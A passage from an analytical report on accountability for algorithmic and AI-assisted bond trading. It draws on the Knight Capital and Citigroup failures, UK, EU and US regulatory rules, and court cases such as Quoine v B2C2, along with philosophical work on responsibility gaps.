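The programme began on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then began to fill customers' orders without registering that it had already filled them. In 45 minutes, 212 small orders led to more than 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order.

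Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind as trading increased. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router. While its technicians looked for the fault on the live system, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too.

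By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. The SEC fined the firm $12 million.

A check on the running total of each order, like the one ESMA now expects, would have stopped the router almost immediately. The SEC similarly noted that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Knight had also missed an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly quoted prices based on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send mistaken orders, and it still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

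### Citigroup, May 2022

The mistake at Citigroup's London trading firm began with a person. Two UK regulators investigated it, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in financial markets. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the fullest account.

On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

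The screen then appeared to confirm the mistaken entry. Because a data feed was unavailable, the software used a default price of −1, and one field showed the basket's value as −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and went ahead without checking other fields on the same screen that showed the correct total.

At 8:56, a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them. A soft block meant to trigger when a whole basket exceeded $100 million did trigger, but because of the missing data, its message showed only that the system couldn't find the basket's value. A second window then showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

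Hard blocks had already removed any order for a single stock that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares, but the London desk had no hard limit on the basket as a whole. A basket of 349 stocks could therefore have reached almost $700 billion without breaching the value limit on any one of them. Citigroup's New York desk had had a basket limit since 2013, set at $4 billion on the day. According to the FCA, the same limit in London would have prevented the incident.

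The remaining orders went to an algorithm that spreads sales over the day, where further controls suspended most of them.

| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system rejected part | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended part during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
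| The rest stayed available to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, including parts of orders that the controls later suspended. One control suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved by more than a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5 to 15 percent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it. At 5 percent, the control would have suspended more orders.

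Live monitoring failed as well. The team that normally watched these orders had handed over to another desk eight minutes earlier because of staff leave. That desk received 284 alerts about large orders and escalated none of them. When share prices fell, its staff called other desks and read news reports to find out why. A second team's system had filtered out nearly all the alerts. It sent an email about the problem at 9:31, more than 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

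The trader, who had approved the basket twice, was the first to find the error, at 9:07, on a different screen that showed the firm's overall exposure. The trader expected to see a long position of just over $1 billion but instead saw a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10.

An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) criticises the firm for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. It also reports that the PRA had repeatedly warned the firm about weak trading controls since 2018.

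In the Citigroup case, the PRA found breaches of its rules on algorithmic trading even though a trader had created and approved the order. This fits ESMA's view that approval doesn't take an order outside the rules. But the case gives only limited support for applying them to a pre-filled bid, because Citigroup's algorithm kept working after the trader's last click.

### Why two failures in shares matter for bonds

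Both failures involved shares, and neither involved AI. Knight's router and the algorithm that spread out Citigroup's sales both followed fixed instructions. The failures still matter for bond desks because most of the missing controls would have checked the orders themselves. A limit on total value stops an order that exceeds it, whether the order comes from a typing error, a pricing model or a language model that misinterpreted an instruction.

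An RFQ desk is less likely to fail as quickly as Knight did, because it can buy only when clients ask it to. Suppose a faulty feed makes a dealer's system bid 50 cents too high per $100 of face value for 45 minutes, and the system wins 200 requests of $500,000 each. The dealer has bought $100 million of bonds and overpaid by $500,000. That loss is small compared with Knight's, but the dealer may need weeks to sell bonds that seldom trade, and their prices could fall further in the meantime.

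The Knight and Citigroup cases offer different lessons for choosing between decision support and automation. Knight's orders went out without anyone's approval, and its staff had no safe way to stop them. At Citigroup, a person approved the order, but automatic blocks did far more than that approval to contain the mistake. A bond desk needs hard limits even if a trader approves its orders, and if it automates, it still needs people who know how to switch the system off.

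### What the FCA found in 2025

The best recent evidence on whether firms have such controls comes from the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The FCA examined a mix of ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. It read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and met the firms to look more closely at particular areas.

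All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Most kept complete lists of their algorithms, and self-assessments had improved since an earlier review in 2018. They released new algorithms slowly, starting with small pilot trades that they examined closely. Some treated a well-established algorithm as new when they moved it to another market. A bond dealer could do the same when it extends automatic quoting from investment-grade to high-yield bonds.

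The weaknesses were mostly in staff knowledge and documentation. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders effectively. Some self-assessments left out whole topics, such as outsourced technology. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for their pre-trade and post-trade controls, and some tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions.

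The FCA mostly writes of "some" or "many" firms without giving numbers, so we can't tell from the review how common each weakness is. The ten firms reviewed, which trade for themselves, may also differ from banks that quote bonds to clients. A favourable assessment also doesn't guarantee that a firm's controls will work. Knight's own staff had concluded that its controls satisfied the market access rule. At Citigroup, a June 2018 internal audit gave a 79 percent rating to the overall effectiveness of controls in the trading business that later made the mistake.

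One finding was that firms using algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the supplier's simulation tests, and some didn't have a good technical understanding of how the supplier had developed the algorithm. A dealer that buys its pricing model without understanding it might not know that the model follows prices down in a fire sale, or how old a quote can be before the model ignores it. The dealer would then have to set its price collars and throttles without knowing which mistakes are most important to catch.

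## Who answers for the trade

The dealer that bid 98.25 after the unnoticed downgrade lost $45,000 on the client's bonds. Overpaying is usually legal, so the first questions come from inside the firm. The head of the desk asks the trader what happened, and a senior manager asks the head of the desk. If the same weakness has produced many bad bids, an outside supervisor may later ask too. What anyone can fairly expect of each person depends on what that person controlled and could have known.

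### From the trader to the vendor

When the system suggests a price, the trader still controls the bid. But if she hadn't heard about the downgrade, she can only answer that nothing on her screen gave her a reason to doubt 98.25. If the quote was automatic, she controlled only earlier choices, such as leaving automatic quoting on for the company's bonds that morning.

The head of the desk sees few individual orders under either decision support or automated trading, but decides what the screen shows, how many bids each trader has to check, and whether a rating change suspends quotes. They can also know in advance that the model ignores ratings, if this is documented and they have read the documentation. When bids go out automatically, the head of the desk may be the last person whose decision affected a given bid.

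Developers choose the model's inputs and its training target. They could know that no input carried news of downgrades, but not that this company was about to be downgraded. They also may not know how the desk uses the model. A developer who builds a tool to advise traders can reasonably leave rating news to the traders. If the desk later lets the tool quote by itself without telling the developer, the desk has made that omission dangerous.

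A senior manager decides whether the firm quotes automatically and how much it spends on controls, usually from summaries that leave out individual orders. The firm directs the work of all these people and owns the records. A software vendor often understands its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, but it doesn't know about the client's order and may not know the dealer's limits.

| Who | Question after an approved bid | Question after an automatic quote | Who can demand an answer |
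|---|---|---|---|
| Trader | Why did she approve 98.25? | Why did she leave these bonds switched on? | Head of the desk, compliance staff |
| Head of the desk | Did she have the news and the time to check? | Why did a downgrade not suspend quotes? | Senior manager, risk management |
| Developer | Why does the model ignore ratings? | Did they know the model would quote alone? | Validator, head of the desk |
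| Senior manager | Did anyone test whether review works? | Why did they allow quoting with these limits? | Board, supervisor |
| Firm | Were its controls adequate? | Were its controls adequate? | Supervisor, clients, courts, shareholders |
| Vendor | Did the product do what the contract promised? | Did the product do what the contract promised? | The dealer |

Daniel Blonshteyn's bond desk at JP Morgan executes most of its trades without a trader. As Barnes reported, he said on a panel in June 2026 that "someone owns that trade, but they don't have to touch it". An owner who never saw a trade can still explain the rules that allowed it, provided they had the power to change or suspend those rules. Without that power, owning the trade only means being named in the incident report. Masaya Okoshi of the asset manager Wellington, speaking on the same panel about the duty to clients, said he couldn't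 look them in the eye and tell them that ChatGPT had decided how to trade their money.

### A firm answers for its vendor's algorithm

ESMA (2026) holds an investment firm fully and solely responsible for complying with MiFID II and RTS 6, even when the firm buys its algorithm or outsources the work. The firm can't transfer this responsibility by contract. A dealer is therefore in breach if its quoting system lacks a required control, even if the system's supplier is a software company outside the EU with no EU licence.

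It would be harsh to hold a dealer responsible for software it had no way to control, so ESMA also describes what the contract with the vendor should secure. The dealer needs access to performance data, test documents and records, and it must be able to suspend the algorithm without the vendor's consent or help. Suppose a rented system starts to overbid at 5 p.m., just after the vendor's support line has closed. A dealer that has to wait until morning for the vendor to switch the system off has not met ESMA's expectations, regardless of how much it loses on the bids.

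The dealer should also help set the price and size limits, since the vendor doesn't know how much risk the dealer wants to take. Macfarlanes adds that firms setting these limits should consider whether a trading signal comes from non-deterministic technology, such as a language model. When the dealer can't check a technical requirement itself, the vendor can guarantee compliance in the contract, but the dealer remains responsible if the guarantee proves false.

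A vendor's guarantee may let the dealer recover some of its money, but it covers only what the vendor promised. A vendor that promised reasonable care in estimating the next trade has not necessarily broken that promise by missing news that was half an hour old. Contracts often also cap damages. If a faulty feed makes the dealer overpay by a total of $500,000 on 200 purchases and the contract caps damages at $100,000, the dealer bears at least $400,000 of the loss, even if the vendor is entirely at fault.

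Responsibility is less clear when several firms handle one order. ESMA says that if one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm is trading algorithmically and must comply with the rules. In *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS says it is unclear how this would work in practice, or whether ESMA had only outsourced execution in mind. CMS adds that unregulated companies increasingly develop algorithms and sell them to regulated firms, so a financial supervisor may have no direct authority over the people who understand the algorithm best.

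### Macquarie and its vendor's bond prices

The US securities regulator, the SEC, reached a similar result without any special rule on algorithms. Its *In the Matter of Macquarie Investment Management Business Trust* (2024) concerns an American fund adviser owned by the Australian group Macquarie. Between January 2017 and April 2021, the adviser bought about 4,900 positions in certain mortgage-backed bonds for its clients. About 90 percent were odd lots, or small positions, which the adviser took to mean less than $1 million. The adviser used the same supplier's prices for odd lots and larger lots, although the supplier had stated that its prices applied to larger lots and that it didn't price odd lots separately.

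Odd lots of these bonds sold at a discount, so the practice created paper profits. If the adviser paid $80,000 for a position worth $100,000 at the vendor's price, the fund would immediately show a gain of $20,000, or 25 percent, although no market price had moved.

In August 2018 the adviser's pricing committee asked the portfolio managers to measure the problem. They estimated that odd lots traded 3 to 28 percent below the vendor's prices, with the largest discounts on the smallest lots. The committee discussed an earlier enforcement case about the same error and considered estimating fair values itself. In September it decided to keep using the vendor's prices without adjustment because this was "industry practice". The adviser's own policies required it to ask dealers for quotes, or to determine a fair value, when the vendor had no suitable price.

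When some investors asked for their money back, the adviser moved their bonds to other accounts it managed, mainly retail mutual funds, often at above-market prices. It made about 465 of these trades directly and about 175 through dealers, who bought the bonds briefly and sold them back. The retail funds therefore absorbed losses that the departing investors would otherwise have taken.

The adviser agreed to pay $79.8 million, including a $70 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. When the SEC (2024) announced the settlement, its regional director Eric Bustillo said that using a pricing service doesn't remove an adviser's duty to value assets accurately. The SEC's order charged only the adviser, not the vendor or the members of the committee.

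This case didn't involve AI, and the vendor had been open about the limits of its prices, so the case provides little guidance on what would happen if a vendor hid a weakness in its model. It does show how much a firm's knowledge can count against it. The committee knew about the discounts and chose to ignore them, which is hard to defend as reliance on an expert. The adviser would have been in difficulty even without the 2018 analysis, because the vendor had told it what the prices didn't cover. A firm therefore isn't necessarily safer if it doesn't investigate its vendor's prices.

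A fund that owns $150,000 of the bond in the running example could make the same mistake with an AI estimate. If it values its holding at a price the model calculated for a $2 million sale, it needs evidence that a small lot would fetch that price too.

### Naming the person or program behind a trade

Investment firms in the EU and the UK report trades to their regulators under rules known as RTS 22. Field 57 of the report identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. According to the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, firms fill it in only when they trade for themselves or have a mandate to decide on a client's behalf. Field 59, covered in the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction*, identifies the person or algorithm that chose the trading venue,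 the firm that received the order, or the conditions of execution.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) explains that persons or algorithms in these roles may be responsible for market abuse. An algorithm's entry is useful mainly because it leads investigators to the people who wrote, approved and ran the algorithm.

Each algorithm has its own identification code, which the firm must use consistently and may not later give to another algorithm. If a dealer's system overpaid ten times for the downgraded company's bonds, a supervisor could find all ten trades by searching for that code. The supervisor might not learn which version of the model was running, because the rules require a separate identification code for each set of programming code or trading strategy, and a model that retrains every week on new data may arguably keep the same one. The dealer's own log has to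 record the version.

In the running example, the dealer buys the bonds for itself, so it fills in both fields. The obvious entry is the trader if she typed the bid, or the algorithm if the system quoted automatically. A pre-filled bid that she approved is harder to classify. When a person and an algorithm both take part in execution, the firm must decide which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. The article on investment decisions has a similar rule for several people but doesn't mention a person and an algorithm deciding together. The European Commission's *RTS on record keeping* (2025), which applies to firms that trade crypto-assets, covers that combination.

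The choice of criteria can make similar desks look different. One dealer may always name the trader, even for bids she approved in two seconds, while another always names the algorithm, even when a trader spent ten minutes checking the price. A supervisor comparing their reports would see only the difference in reporting policy. Regulators would learn more if firms also recorded whether the trader changed the price and how long she had to decide.

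Before the rules took effect, traders and technologists also argued about how senior the named person could be. In *Investment and Execution Decision Maker* (2017), a discussion on an industry forum, Carl Erdly suggested that a firm could in theory name the head of trading for everything the team did. Silvano Stagni replied that senior management might be responsible for an investment decision, but that the entry for execution should name the person who organised it. Stagni's reading is more useful to an investigator, who could not tell who acted if every trade report named the same manager.

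The FCA and ESMA have been consulting on simpler reports since 2025, so the fields may change. In the US, TRACE has no comparable field for an algorithm.

### Senior managers and certified staff in the UK

The UK also makes individuals answer directly to the regulators. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, the regulators approve a firm's most senior managers before they start the job. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine that manager, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken.

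One $45,000 loss would rarely lead to such a case, since a bad trade isn't in itself a breach. A case would be more likely if the firm had bought bonds after ten earlier downgrades, the risk team had reported each one, and the responsible manager had refused to pay for a rating feed. Since 2018, the PRA has expected banks to identify which senior managers are responsible for algorithmic trading. In its principles on model risk, it also expects a bank to make one senior manager responsible for how the bank manages its models.

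Relying on a supplier doesn't necessarily protect a senior manager. In 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer platform that locked many customers out of their accounts. The PRA found that he had not done enough to check a supplier's assurance that it was ready. A manager who accepts a vendor's statement that its pricing model is safe for automatic quoting takes a similar risk.

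Below this level, the firm itself must certify each year that people in certain roles are fit to do them. One such role, the algorithmic trading function, covers staff who approve the release of a trading algorithm or a material change to it, and staff who monitor whether it complies with the rules. It would normally cover a desk head who authorised automatic quotes. A developer who only writes the model falls outside it. A trader who deals with clients needs certification for that work anyway. In 2025, the Treasury proposed removing the certification requirements from legislation and letting the regulators write more flexible ones.

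The FCA has chosen to apply this regime to AI instead of writing separate rules. That choice leaves some doubt about what counts as a reasonable step when a manager can't fully understand the model. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on who should answer for harm caused by AI.

### How far FINRA's rules reach bond algorithms

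In the US, FINRA requires every broker-dealer to supervise its securities business, including its bond desk. The firm must have written procedures and assign each type of business to a qualified supervisor. A dealer that quotes automatically must therefore have someone responsible for supervising the quotes, although no rule requires a person to approve each one.

FINRA's registration rule for algorithm developers has a narrower scope. Since 2017, people primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing an algorithmic trading strategy, and those who supervise that work day to day, have had to pass an examination and register as securities traders. The rule covers strategies in shares, options, preferred stock and convertible bonds (which an investor can exchange for shares), but not ordinary corporate bonds. In the running example, the developer of the dealer's quoting system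 doesn't have to register for the client's bond, but probably would if the bond were convertible.

This difference is hard to justify by the software's risk, since a faulty quoting system can overpay for either kind of bond. It probably reflects FINRA's concern about high-speed trading in shares when it wrote the rule. FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, does address AI agents regardless of what they trade. The risks it lists are that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and take steps that are hard to trace. The report creates no new duties, so a bond dealer that uses an agent still answers for it under the general supervision rule.

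### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

A dealer that discovers its mistake may want to cancel the trade. Under the doctrine of unilateral mistake, a court can sometimes undo a contract if one party was mistaken about its terms and the other knew of the mistake. When two programs make the contract, the staff on both sides may be unaware of it at the time.

The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. In April 2017, Quoine failed to update some of its systems, and the program that normally supplied most of the exchange's quotes stopped working. The exchange then automatically closed positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, which meant buying ether, a cryptocurrency, at the best price available. Almost the only offers left were B2C2's. Maxime Boonen,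 who programmed B2C2's software, had set a backup price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case the software lacked market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so B2C2 sold at roughly 250 times that. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four of the five judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades. They looked to the programmer's knowledge because an algorithm of this kind generally does only what its programmer set it to do, as RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains. They asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept his backup price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such a mistake.

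The lower court had considered the programmer's state of mind only at the time he wrote the software. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the Court of Appeal extended the period up to the time the contract was made. A programmer who discovers that an exchange is malfunctioning and lets the program keep trading can't rely on having been innocent when he wrote it.

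Boonen did not know of the mistake, and the judges found it was the wrong kind of mistake in any case. As Asia Law Network explains, the customers on the other side had misunderstood how the platform worked, not the contract's terms. Quoine was responsible for setting limits that would block trades at such prices. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

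On the majority's reasoning, the dealer in the running example would have to keep the bonds, because it meant to bid 98.25 and was mistaken only about what they were worth. The client's programmer had set the system to accept a bid close to the reference price, and honest dealers routinely make such bids. The result might be different if the dealer had mistyped 982.50 and the client's software was written to accept any absurdly high bid before a person could withdraw it. Mance's test would make little difference at 98.25, because a client who saw that bid beside others near 96.00 might suspect an error but could also believe that one dealer badly wanted the bonds. Many trading platforms also have their own rules on cancelling obvious errors, which could settle the dispute before it reached a court.

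The majority's test was written for deterministic programs, which always respond to the same inputs in the same way. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when a program is not deterministic. A language-model agent might accept a price that neither its developer nor its user had considered. The user who wrote the instruction seems the closest match to Boonen, but may understand far less about how the program behaves. The UK Supreme Court remarked in 2018 that courts would "no doubt" be able to find the governing mind of robots, as they do for companies. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020) noted that no UK court had yet needed to do so.

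### A disputed stop-loss in an AI-run fund

The parties in Tyndaris v VWM, a London court case, disagreed about which decisions the AI was supposed to make, whereas everyone in Quoine agreed on what the program had done. Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, agreed in 2017 to run an account for VWM with an AI system, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments*. VWM was the investment company of Samathur Li, a property investor from Hong Kong. The system, K1, came from an Austrian developer, 42.cx, and searched online sources for signs of investors' mood.

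The largest loss came after US inflation data moved the American share market against the fund. Financial Advisor's *Who to take to court when a robot loses your fortune* reports that a stop-loss, an instruction to close a position once it has lost a set amount, took effect at 1.4 percent and cost the fund $20.5 million. Shares recovered within hours. Li's lawyers called the threshold "crude and inappropriate".

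Li said that Tyndaris had told him K1 would calculate a suitable stop-loss every day. Raffaele Costa, the head of Tyndaris, denied this and said he had told Li that people would set it. Daniel Mattes, the founder of 42.cx, said K1 was never designed to set stop-losses and only produced signals about market mood. If Mattes was right, a person had chosen the threshold and could explain it, and K1 was a decision-support tool for that part of the trade, however Tyndaris had described the fund.

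Bloomberg's *‘Captain Magic’ Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund* reports that Tyndaris sued for $3 million in unpaid fees and VWM counterclaimed for $23 million, arguing that Costa had exaggerated what the technology could do. The main legal issue was therefore what one person had promised another. NZ Herald's *So who caused the loss of Li's lamented millions?* listed the other candidates for blame, including the developer and the employees who should have watched K1's decisions, but none of them had made the contract with VWM.

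The court scheduled a trial for April 2020, but no published judgment appears to have decided who was responsible. The case therefore set no precedent on AI. It does suggest an easy precaution for a bond desk, which is to record whether a person or a program sets each limit and each price, and to give the client the same description.

### Whether a responsibility gap exists

These legal rules settle who must pay or report. Philosophers have also asked whether anyone deserves blame when a learning machine causes harm. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act on them. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. He concludes that nobody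 then has enough control to be responsible, so society must either do without such machines or accept the gap.

The $45,000 loss is a poor example of Matthias's gap. The model learned from data, but anyone who read its list of inputs could have predicted that it would ignore a downgrade. The argument would fit better if weekly retraining made the model overbid for one type of bond and nobody could find out why. Even then, the dealer would have known that the model sometimes makes unexplained errors, and could have set lower limits. Knowing how often errors happen doesn't give anyone control over a particular one, as Matthias could reply, but people regularly accept responsibility for risks they choose to run without knowing when the harm will come.

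M. C. Elish worries that people will blame someone who had too little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers, because the operator takes the blame and this protects the system's reputation. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which public accounts focused on the errors of people whose instruments and automation had confused them.

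A trader with five seconds to veto the bid of 98.25 is in that position. The transaction report may name her, and her manager can point out that she had the chance to stop the trade. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a related complaint about AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that developers leave nearly all the work of oversight to users by telling them, in guidelines and warning messages, to check the output, while the products give users almost no means of doing it well.

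Regulators don't always blame the trader alone. After the Citigroup error of 2022, in which a trader dismissed hundreds of warnings, the two UK regulators fined the firm and put much of the blame on its controls. Their notices don't show how firms themselves treat traders, and managers can cut a bonus or end a career without publishing their reasons.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for the kind of control that would justify holding someone responsible. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for its effects.

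The bid of 98.25 fails the tracking condition because the system didn't respond to the downgrade, which was a strong reason to bid less. A trader's approval doesn't change this unless the trader took the downgrade into account. An automatic system with a rating feed could meet the condition without anyone approving its trades. The tracing condition is met if a desk head understood the model's limits and authorised its use, but not if the firm bought the model without anyone understanding it.

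This is more useful to a trading desk than asking whether a person is in the loop, but it leaves open whose reasons the system should track. The overpriced bid was bad for the dealer but worth $45,000 to the client. When two firms trade, it seems natural for each firm's system to track that firm's reasons, within the law. The answer is less obvious for the Macquarie adviser, which owed a duty both to the investors who were leaving and to the funds that bought their bonds.

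In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that the gap appears only if we treat responsibility as a single thing that one person must fully deserve. In practice, holding someone responsible can mean asking for their reasons, judging what an action shows about their values, or imposing a penalty, and a different person may be the right target for each. He also thinks some of these responses can sensibly be directed at the machine, for example by correcting it.

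After the $45,000 loss, the head of the desk can explain why a downgrade didn't stop the quotes, the developer can add the missing feed, and the firm can bear the cost. A shareholder or supervisor would want little else after a purely financial loss. Suspending the algorithm prevents further losses, although this is more maintenance than punishment. None of these responses establishes that anyone deserved blame, and someone who believes there is a responsibility gap could object on that basis. The objection has little force for this loss, because a dealer can accept that an honest mistake was nobody's fault and still expect someone to fix its cause.

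Tigard shows that a firm can usually find someone suitable to answer, but the firm may still ask the wrong person. After the automatic quote, it has little choice but to question whoever set the rules. But after the approved bid, it can question only the trader, who is easy to identify and may have had the least chance of knowing about the downgrade.
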